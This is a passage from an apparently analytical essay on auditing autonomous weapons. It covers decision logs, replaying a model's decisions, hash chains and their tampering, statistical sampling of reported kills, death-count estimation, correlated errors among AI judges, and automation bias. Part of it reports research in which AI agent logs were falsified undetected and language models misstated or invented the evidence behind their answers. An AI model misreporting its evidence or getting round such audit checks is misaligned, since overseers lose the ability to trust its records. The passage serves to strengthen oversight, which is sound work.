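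Existing law can assign responsibility fairly well once the facts are known, but in al-Qaim, investigators could not obtain a basic fact about the strike. The Pentagon could fix that without a treaty. In its revision of Directive 3000.09, it could set a retention period for logs, name a reviewer from outside the unit and extend the rule to software that proposes targets. It could keep the logs classified and still let inspectors with clearance read them. A treaty would add more in countries whose armies have no such rule, but their governments would have to accept it, and Russia has resisted binding rules in the UN talks.

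## What a usable decision log would have to contain

Directive 3000.09 requires American autonomous weapons to be auditable but does not list what their logs must contain. Civilian rules are not much more specific. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but will require many high-risk civilian systems to record events automatically from December 2027. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, urged standards bodies to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. Researchers have since designed and tested parts of such a log, mostly for software agents and robots rather than weapons.

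### What to keep

The log from the hypothetical drone attack on a person in a strip of farmland had nine fields and only one image. A fuller log would contain the following.

| What to keep | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data from the whole flight | What the person was holding, and what happened before the attack |
| The trained model, its version and its settings | Which program made the decision, and what score it needed to attack |
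| Orders and limits in force, with every change | Whether the drone was inside its permitted area and time |
| Targets the software rejected | Whether it could tell fighters from other people |
| Human inputs | Who described the target, who launched the drone and whether anyone tried to stop it |
| Times from synchronised clocks | Whether an order to stop came before the weapon release |

The log would have to record the drone's settings, which are easy to overlook. If an officer lowers the minimum score for an attack from 0.9 to 0.6, the drone will attack more people, but its software version will stay the same.

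A usable log would have to record rejected targets, because a list of attacks cannot show how selective the software was. Suppose a week's logs contain 40 attacks on "armed persons". If the drones detected 4,000 people that week and left 3,960 of them alone, the software was at least selective. If they detected only 40, it may label everyone as armed. The 40 attack entries could look the same in both cases.

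In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a physicist who studies arms control, proposes unusually thorough records of human inputs to remotely controlled weapons. Armies would save the video and data on the operator's screen, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, every command, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. With an autonomous weapon, most of the human decisions come before launch, so records of them belong in the file kept at the launch site.

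An investigator can put most events in order even if the enemy jams the satellite time signal, provided the unit compares the drone's clock with its own before launch and records the difference. An ordinary quartz clock typically drifts by only about 20 millionths of a second every second, which adds up to 0.024 seconds over a 20-minute flight.

### A trial in a simulated warehouse

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a framework called TRACE that makes a robot log much of this at every decision. For each object it detects, the robot records a label, a confidence score and the sensor data behind them. It also records the action it chose, the alternatives, a reason, and what would have changed the choice. In one example, a robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. It logged a collision risk of 0.70 and recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker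 had been at least two metres away. A drone could similarly log that it would not have attacked if the confidence score had been below 0.80.

Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decision cycles in five scenarios, including a clear path and a forklift on a collision course. On average, the log linked 98.6% of the factors behind a decision to a sensor reading. Logging took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision, and decisions were 100 milliseconds apart.

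These results are encouraging about computing time, although a drone's small computer might be slower. They are weak evidence about reliability, because at ten decisions a second, 500 decisions amount to 50 seconds of operation. Temel also chose how often each fault occurred in the simulation, for example by corrupting 3% of the links between objects and sensor data, so the 98.6% largely reflects those choices. Temel did not test the system on a physical robot, and no investigator tried to use the logs.

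### How much storage it takes

Video takes up most of the space. At 5 megabits a second, a 20-minute flight produces

5 megabits × 1,200 seconds = 6,000 megabits = 750 megabytes.

At that rate, 200,000 flights would produce 150 terabytes of data, which fits on eight 20-terabyte hard drives. Ukrainian crews entered 1.8 million mission results in September 2026. If each of those missions lasted 20 minutes, their data would fit on about 68 such drives.

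Video at that rate is compressed, however, and compression discards detail that the software may have used, so an exact replay needs the original images. A thermal camera that takes 30 images a second, each with 640 by 512 pixels and two bytes per pixel, produces about 24 gigabytes in 20 minutes. For 200,000 flights that would be about 4,700 terabytes, which is expensive but possible for a large military. A cheaper option is to keep compressed video of the whole flight and the original images from the ten seconds around each attack, which add about 200 megabytes per attack.

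The decision records are smaller. Temel estimates that TRACE would produce 70 to 175 megabytes an hour, or less than 60 megabytes in 20 minutes. Temel also estimates that 100,000 robots running all day would produce more than 30 petabytes (30,000 terabytes) of logs in six months. The same number of attack drones would produce less because they fly for much less of the day.

Storing the data is therefore easier than recovering or reading it. Many of these drones destroy themselves, and sending 750 megabytes over a radio link of one megabit a second would take 100 minutes, five times as long as the flight. Watching 200,000 flights of 20 minutes at normal speed would take about 67,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 430 full-time analysts.

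### Replaying a decision

A reviewer who has the inputs and the software can try a replay, which requires running the model again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) distinguishes this from playing back the model's stored outputs. Playback helps reconstruct the order of events, but it would reproduce a forged output just as it would a real one.

Replays can be exact, but one missing value can prevent this. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports exact replays of all 400 simulated robot episodes when the replays used a saved internal number from which the physics software starts its next calculation. Without that number, none of 33 replays was exact. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 80 of 111 runs in which AI agents tried to repair software. Most of the replay failures came from commands that print something different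 each time they run.

A version number may not be enough to reproduce the software's behavior, because the chip matters as well. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same language model can answer the same question differently on different graphics chips. Computers round after each addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

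Such differences are usually tiny, so they would change a drone's decision only when its score was very close to the threshold. Cooper and colleagues removed them from the main calculations by fixing the order of addition, and got identical results on three types of chip. They also found that comparisons for one model failed when tests ran past midnight, because its standard instructions automatically included the current date. A drone's log needs to include such automatic inputs as well as the camera images.

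Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, note that designers may add randomness to a weapon's behavior so that enemies cannot learn to manipulate it. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the log should record the seed to let a reviewer reproduce them. If the numbers come from a physical source, such as electrical noise, the log has to contain the numbers themselves.

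A robot runs several programs at once, and small delays can alter the order in which they exchange messages, which can change the result too. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fed the same recorded laser scans to a program that estimates a vehicle's position. With standard robot software, one processor gave the same result every time, two gave varying results, and a fourth was too slow for the program to work. When the researchers forced the programs to run in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result. They intend this method for simulation and debugging, not for robots at work, so a drone's log would need to record the order in which its programs handled their messages.

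A model that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to replay, because version 3.2.1 at noon may differ from version 3.2.1 an hour later. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists such changes in behaviour among the problems that rules for older weapons did not anticipate. The drone could save a copy of its model every time it changes. A model of 10 million two-byte numbers takes 20 megabytes, so one copy a minute for 20 minutes would take 400 megabytes, which is less than the video. It would be simpler to forbid learning in flight and update the model only at the base, where engineers can test each version and give it a new number.

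An inexact replay can still be informative. If a reviewer runs the software 100 times on the stored data and 97 runs end in a decision to attack, the recorded attack was typical of that software. If only three do, either the attack was a rare outcome or something in the log is missing or false.

### A hash chain with three entries

A replay is also unreliable if someone has edited the stored data. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's code, so the latest code depends on the whole log.

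In a toy version with two-digit codes, each new code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The log has three entries: a confidence score of 52, a weapon release at 34 seconds past the minute, and 1 reported death. An officer then changes the 52 to 92 to make the drone's confidence look higher.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Calculation after the change | New code |
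|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 × 7 + 52 = 52 | 52 | 0 × 7 + 92 = 92 | 92 |
| Release | 52 × 7 + 34 = 398 | 98 | 92 × 7 + 34 = 678 | 78 |
| Deaths | 98 × 7 + 1 = 687 | 87 | 78 × 7 + 1 = 547 | 47 |

If the officer changes the score but leaves the old codes in place, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get different codes. If the officer recalculates all three codes, the log is consistent again but ends in 47 instead of 87. The auditor can detect this only if someone outside the officer's control has kept a copy of the 87.

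With such a simple formula, the officer could also restore the code to 87 by changing the number of deaths to 41. Real hash functions produce much longer codes, and their designers try to make it practically impossible to find a false entry that produces the same code.

The officer could also delete the last entry, and the remaining two would still form a valid chain ending in 98. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for software that screens genetic designs, warns about both methods. It recommends giving the latest code to a second party and recording the number of entries separately.

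For weapons, an international body could be that second party. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that each state keep its own records of attacks and regularly give inspectors only the hash codes and times. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors could ask for the record of a particular attack and check it against the code. The times alone would reveal when and how often a state had attacked, so Gubrud and Altmann are too optimistic in saying that a thief who stole the codes would learn nothing useful. The thief could also guess a short entry such as "1 killed" by calculating the code for each likely count, unless the state had added a long secret random number to the entry.

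### What an intact log cannot prove

If the codes match, an auditor has good evidence that nobody has altered the log since the owner handed them over, but the entries may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with software that runs an AI coding agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, then made the software write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Digital signatures have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

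Logs can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues examined a widely used program that accepts only one command at a time from its AI model. When the model sent several together, the program rejected them and recorded neither the commands nor the rejection. Logs from 19 of 28 runs had this or a similar gap but still looked orderly.

Careful reading is not enough to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked people to identify the altered ones. By majority vote, groups of three readers noticed 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing logs with a separate record of the messages to and from the model worked much better, finding 64 of 66 alterations in one test with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

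A drone could carry a similar second recorder, made by a different company and wired directly to the camera and the weapon release. It could expose an attack missing from the drone's own log or a substituted image. Auditors could also check the logs against stock records. If a unit drew 50 exploding drones and returned eight, its logs should account for the other 42. But neither method could show that someone logged as an "armed person" was really a farmer, because the second recorder would receive the same image as the first and stock records only count drones.

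Zhao's method helps an auditor decide what the surviving records can establish. Suppose a brigade claims that all 500 of its attacks in March were inside the permitted areas. Before reading any logs, the auditor specifies which orders define the areas, which attacks count, which records would settle the claim, and who wrote them. One reliable record of an attack outside its permitted area contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs the position of every attack and independent evidence that the list of attacks is complete. If 499 attacks were inside the areas and the record of the other is lost, the claim is undecidable.

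### Verifying who pulled the trigger

Some drones can attack either under remote control or on their own, so an investigator may need to find out which happened. Under Altmann's plan, a treaty would require a person to control every attack, and each control station and weapon would carry a recorder. Altmann calls this recorder a glass box because inspectors would know exactly how it works. When an operator ordered an attack, the box at the control station would compute a hash code of the record and send it to the box on the weapon. Inspectors could later check that the weapon had received the code and that the order came before the shot. An order timed at 14:07:33.2 and a shot at 14:07:34.0 would pass the timing check. If the weapon's box held no code for a shot, the state would have to explain why.

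A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station just before the attack. This requires a radio link, so it would not work for drones like those near Bakhmut, which Altmann's treaty would ban anyway.

The plan could show that somebody pressed a button, but not that this person had judged the target. An operator who approves everything the software proposes would leave the same codes and the same film of hands on the controls as one who assesses each target. A state could also use weapons it never registered. Altmann accepts that the possibilities for cheating need systematic study, and considers a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology or cost. He is probably right about large, expensive drones, but a sealed recorder might add noticeably to the price of a plywood Molniya drone.

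Other methods do not depend on the owner's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for outward signs of autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a human, groups too large for the available operators to control, and recovered drones that cannot receive commands. None of these is conclusive. A large group, for example, may be following preprogrammed routes.

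The absence of a specialised AI chip does not seem to be strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, though Kallenborn treats it as such. The Phalanx gun is decades older than such chips, and Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire on their own. Outward signs are more useful for deciding which attacks to investigate. Altmann suggests that inspectors demand the sealed records when a weapon reacted suspiciously fast.

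### Why a record is not a reason

Temel counted 98.1% of TRACE's decisions as reconstructable, meaning that the log contained the action, the alternatives and a reason. The test did not check whether the reason was true. It may well have been true for the robot that stopped, because its planning software compared a distance and a risk with fixed limits. But the log could not show why the robot had classified the object as a pedestrian. Similarly, with a drone, an investigator often most needs to know why the software labelled someone an "armed person". That label has no written criteria like Patriot's, because the software computes it from millions of learned numbers.

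Engineers can explain such a label in several ways. A heat map colours the parts of the image that supposedly affected the result most. A list of factors might attribute 60% of the score to a long object and 25% to the person's posture. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) described both methods when the Pentagon's research agency was spending millions on explainable AI. Language models can also write a rationale, such as "adult with a rifle walking towards friendly troops".

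Any of these can look convincing and still be wrong about what the software computed. An engineer can check a heat map by covering the part it highlights. If covering a supposed rifle that the map highlights lowers the score only from 0.91 to 0.90, the map is misleading. The engineer can also replace the model's learned numbers with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was not showing what the model had learned.

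Temel cites a 2019 experiment by Jain and Wallace on attention weights, which are numbers inside some models that engineers often read as a measure of how much each part of the input mattered. Jain and Wallace found that these weights often did not reflect what had caused the output.

In the more recent study by Dai and colleagues, three language models read logs, answered questions, and quoted the passages behind each answer. They also judged whether each passage was more than the agent's own account of itself. All three overestimated how much of their evidence met that standard, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material. These models were reading logs and not choosing targets, so the figures cannot be applied to weapons, but they give good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its evidence.

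Salmanowitz raised the idea that a weapon could be allowed to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. If the explanation did not match the computation behind the attack, the weapon could attack for a bad reason and log a good one, which would leave an investigator worse off than having no explanation.

Kwik and Van Engers argue that using a completely opaque system could violate the law of war, because commanders could not foresee its actions and investigators could not explain them. Cobbe and colleagues put less weight on explaining the model, since many faults come from what people use it for or assume about it. The strike on the school in Minab supports their view, because even a perfect explanation of the software would not have helped much if nobody checked the age of the images.

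### Testing altered images

An auditor can find out a good deal about why software attacked someone without understanding how the software works. The auditor changes one thing in the stored image at a time, runs the software again and compares the scores. In the invented case of the farmer, suppose the drone attacks at scores of 0.80 or more and the tests give these results.

| Image | Score for "armed person" |
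|---|---|
| Original, a man with a spade in a field | 0.91 |
| Spade removed | 0.89 |
| Spade replaced with a rifle | 0.93 |
| Same man and spade, but on a road | 0.31 |

The spade made almost no difference, but the field made a large one, perhaps because most of the fighters in the training images were standing in fields. If the auditor finds the same pattern with hundreds of other images, that is strong evidence of a dangerous fault, even if nobody can identify the numbers in the model that cause it. The manufacturer could have run the same tests before selling the drone, which would help a court decide whether the mistake was foreseeable.

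The auditor needs the right version of the software, which outside investigators may not be able to get. Edited images can also mislead, because an unnatural edge around the man might lower the score by itself. The auditor can check for this by cutting the man out and pasting him back into the same field. If the score stays near 0.91, the editing probably did not cause the drop.

More seriously, the auditor can discover only the effects of changes that somebody thinks to try. If the software was reacting to the warm engine of a tractor behind the farmer, changing the spade will never reveal it. Heat maps and written rationales are useful even when they are unreliable, because they can suggest what to change next. If a map highlights the tractor, the auditor can remove it and see whether the score falls.

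## Checking a sample, or having software check everything

Testing altered images can take an engineer a day or more per attack, so an auditor with thousands of reported kills has to either check a few records thoroughly or have software check them all. Pollsters and epidemiologists have used samples for decades, and their methods also work on kill records.

In an invented example, a military's drones log 10,000 kills in a year. An auditor draws 300 of them at random, but only after the military has handed over the complete list, so that no unit can alter the chosen records. Independent evidence, such as footage from a second drone or a hospital record, exists for 180 of the 300. Reviewers study this evidence and uphold 162 kills, meaning they agree that the drone killed a lawful target as logged. The apparent accuracy is 162 ÷ 180 = 90%.

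### The 120 kills without evidence

The auditor drew 300 kills and knows nothing about 120 of them, so the other 180 may not be a random sample of all 10,000. If they were, the usual margin of error would put the true accuracy between about 86% and 94%.

| Assumption about the 120 | Correct kills out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 162 | 54% |
| As accurate as the other 180 | 270 | 90% |
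| All correct | 282 | 94% |

The range from 54% to 94% is 40 points wide, which matches the 40% of the sample that lacked evidence (120 of 300). The economist Charles Manski shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the width of the range always equals the share of missing cases if the researcher assumes nothing about them. A bigger sample doesn't narrow the range. If the auditor drew 3,000 kills and 40% again lacked evidence, the margin of error would shrink to less than 1.5 points either way, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

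To report 90%, the auditor must assume that the evidence is missing at random, meaning that its absence is unrelated to whether the kill was correct. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe events. It is particularly doubtful in war. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a study of deaths in Gaza, describes how damaged hospitals and people missing under rubble make deaths harder to record. A drone that hits a house is probably more likely to kill a family than one that hits a trench, and the rubble hides the bodies. In that case, the 120 would contain more wrong kills than the 180.

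The bias could also run in the opposite direction, making 90% too low. A dead farmer's relatives may take him to hospital and talk to journalists, while an enemy army buries its soldiers without telling anyone. Wrong kills would then leave more evidence than correct ones. The auditor can't determine from the 180 documented cases which bias is larger.

The auditor can narrow the range by sorting the missing cases by reason, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does with missing HIV results in Malawi. Suppose a faulty batch of memory cards destroyed the footage of 40 of the 120 kills. The fault probably had nothing to do with who died, so the auditor can reasonably assume that 90% of those 40, or 36, were correct. The range for the whole sample then narrows to between 66% and 93%.

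Sending investigators to a random 30 of the 120 sites would be better still. If they settle every case and uphold 18, or 60%, the best estimate for the whole sample is (162 + 72) ÷ 300 = 78%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The auditor would learn more from those 30 difficult visits than from another 2,700 records with the same gaps.

### Reviewers who uphold wrong kills

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they uphold 99% of correct kills but also 50% of wrong ones, perhaps because a body in a field looks much the same whether it is a soldier's or a farmer's. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests corrects for this:

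true share correct = (share upheld − share of wrong kills upheld) ÷ (share of correct kills upheld − share of wrong kills upheld)

= (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (0.99 − 0.50) ≈ 0.82.

So about 147 of the 180 kills were correct and 33 were wrong. The reviewers upheld nearly all of the 147 and about half of the 33, for a total of 162. With this correction, the range for all 300 kills falls from 54–94% to 49–89%.

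To learn the reviewers' error rates, the auditor has to test the reviewers on cases where the truth is known, such as that of a man whom a drone unit reported killed but who later turned up in a prison camp. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for AI models that grade other models' answers, and includes the uncertainty from the test cases in the final margin of error. That uncertainty can be large. If the 50% comes from only 40 known wrong kills, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and the corrected accuracy anywhere from 86% down to 74%.

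*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

The formula also becomes unstable when reviewers can barely tell correct kills from wrong ones. If they uphold 80% of wrong kills, the same 90% result implies an accuracy of 53%, and if they uphold 85%, it implies 36%. If they uphold wrong kills as often as correct ones, their verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero.

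Reviewers' accuracy can also vary with the kind of case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well an AI judge could tell right from wrong biology answers by two other models. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Taking a correction for the judge's errors on one model and applying it to another can even reverse which model appears more accurate. Reviewers who are good at recognising burnt-out tanks may similarly be poor at telling soldiers from civilians, so an auditor needs test cases of both.

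### When a sample finds no errors

Suppose instead that evidence exists for all 300 kills and perfect reviewers find no errors. There could still be errors among the kills they didn't review. If 1% of all kills were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 100 wrongful deaths among the 10,000 kills.

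Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it in planning for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

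*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report finding none. If reviewers notice only half of wrongful kills, finding none in a sample of 300 is still consistent with an error rate of 2%, or 200 wrongful deaths in 10,000 kills.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault causes one wrong kill in every 1,000, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 kills, or about 2,600 if the findings only have to cover the 10,000 kills. NATO's Kosovo survey spent almost a week of one person's work on each pilot report. At that pace, 300 checks would take six or seven people a year, and 3,000 would take about 65 people a year.

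### Complaints, low scores and random draws

When there are obvious places to look, random checking can find fewer errors for more work. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 kills are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. If villagers complain about 100 attacks and are right about 60, reviewers who follow up the complaints find four times as many errors with a third of the work.

An auditor should investigate those complaints but can learn little from them about the other 9,900 kills. Complaints depend on a witness surviving, knowing whom to contact and not being afraid to do so. Reviewing the kills with the lowest confidence scores has a similar weakness, because it misses mistakes with high scores, such as the invented farmer with a spade, who scored 0.91. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with people who seek a test because they feel ill. *From case counts to probability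 sampling* uses a simulated epidemic to compare counts from such non-random testing with estimates from random samples.

The auditor can get some of the benefits of both by sampling at random within groups. Suppose the auditor checks 150 of the 1,000 lowest-scoring kills and finds 30 wrong (20%), then checks 150 of the other 9,000 and finds six wrong (4%). That implies 200 wrong kills in the first group and 360 in the second, or 5.6% of all 10,000. The raw error rate, 36 in 300 or 12%, is more than twice as high because the auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the doubtful cases.

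### Deaths that no system reported

Checking a sample of reported kills can't reveal deaths that nobody reported. Researchers estimate how many such deaths there were by comparing separate lists of the dead, a method called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals.

In the Kosovo war of 1999, a group from the American Bar Association interviewed refugees and compiled a list of 1,528 people killed. Human Rights Watch separately listed 685. Only 108 people were on both lists, so the lawyers had recorded about 16% of the deaths that Human Rights Watch knew of. If they had also recorded about 16% of all deaths, the total was

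1,528 × 685 ÷ 108 ≈ 9,691.

This requires several assumptions:

- Being on one list must not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If both groups interviewed people in the same refugee camps, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.
- At least one of the lists must give everyone a roughly equal chance of appearing. A family that died together, with no surviving relatives or neighbours to report it, may have had no chance of appearing on any list.
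- Researchers must match names correctly. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, which used the method in Yemen, warns that complicated or misremembered names can hide matches. If 20 more people had really been on both Kosovo lists, the estimate would have fallen to about 8,177.

With more than two lists, researchers can allow for some dependence between them, but they must still assume something about the people missing from every list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, used all four available Kosovo lists, which together named 4,400 dead. They estimated 9,691 deaths if the lawyers' list and Human Rights Watch's were independent, and 16,941 under a more complicated assumption that earlier researchers had used. They consider independence more plausible because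 the two groups worked separately and covered similar areas, but the data cannot show which assumption is right. They also argue that researchers who can't justify any assumption should not publish an estimate.

The method is most convincing when the lists overlap heavily. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* compared three lists that together named 69 people killed by the end of February 2019. It estimated that the lists had missed about six more, with a plausible range of two to 31.

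*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital lists, an online survey and social media obituaries, and estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with a range of about 55,300 to 78,500. According to The Lancet's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, the Health Ministry had counted 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate. The ministry had produced both the hospital lists and the survey, so the two may not have been independent, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

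To use this method on drone attacks, an auditor would have to match deaths by time and place, because a drone's log seldom contains a name. The lists would also have to record what killed each person, or the result would include deaths from artillery. Even then, the result would not show how many of the dead were fighters.

### An AI reviewer with the same blind spot

A sample leaves most records unread, so a natural proposal is to have AI review all of them. Analysts in Kyiv already examine every claimed hit by hand, but that takes many people. In another invented example, 500 of 10,000 reported kills (5%) are wrong, and an AI checker catches 90% of the wrong ones it can recognise.

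| | Independent checker | Checker that shares the weapon's blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kills | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong kills the checker cannot recognise | 0 | 300 |
| Wrong kills it catches | 450 | 180 |
| Wrong kills that remain | 50 (0.5%) | 320 (3.2%) |

The 300 unrecognisable errors might all involve farmers with tools, if neither program was trained on enough pictures of them. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 90% catch rate based on tests with other errors, but the checker would catch only 36% of the errors in this audit.

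Recent studies of language models suggest that such shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

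Using more capable models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a different measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

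Hossain and colleagues also calculated how many independent judges a group is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, the group is worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) judges. The researchers made ten judges from five smaller models by giving each model two styles of prompt. These ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth

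10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 judges.

The three stronger models had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. If all three approved a drone's kill, an auditor should not treat that as three separate confirmations.

Mixing different kinds of models can help. Adding five smaller models to a group of six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge, a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

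All these models judged text, not thermal images, so their exact correlations don't apply to drones. An AI reviewer of drone attacks could do worse if it had only the weapon's own image to judge, so it would need outside evidence such as satellite pictures. Even without that evidence, it could still use the records to find faults such as an attack outside the permitted area or two units claiming the same kill, neither of which requires it to recognise whether a target was a farmer.

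### When people defer to the software

People would still have to decide what to do with the AI's verdicts. They tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead someone to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, while young, university-educated members of the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after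 adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging evidence that training can help, though the public had taken the test three years earlier and the cadets may have been better at identifying aircraft. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so automation bias was not their most common mistake. But the experiment did not test whether people miss errors that the software doesn't flag. That gap matters most if AI clears thousands of records and people read only the ones it flags.

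Experts can be much more vulnerable than the cadets were. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the effect was weaker or absent when experts did their real work.

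The effort a correction takes also matters. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A military should therefore expect its reviewers to miss more errors if they must write a page to overrule the software but can approve its verdict with one click. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

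Having people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Reviewing all 10,000 kills this way would cancel out the time the AI saves, but reviewing a random sample of the records the AI has cleared is practical.

Suppose the checker with the blind spot catches 180 wrong kills and also flags 190 correct ones by mistake. Of the 9,630 it clears, 320 (3.3%) are wrong. The auditor draws 300 of the cleared records and, as before, finds independent evidence for 180 of them. Those 180 should include about six wrong kills. If the reviewers recognise half of the wrong kills they see, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the missing evidence is unrelated to the errors. If seeing the AI's approval first means they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to about 45%.
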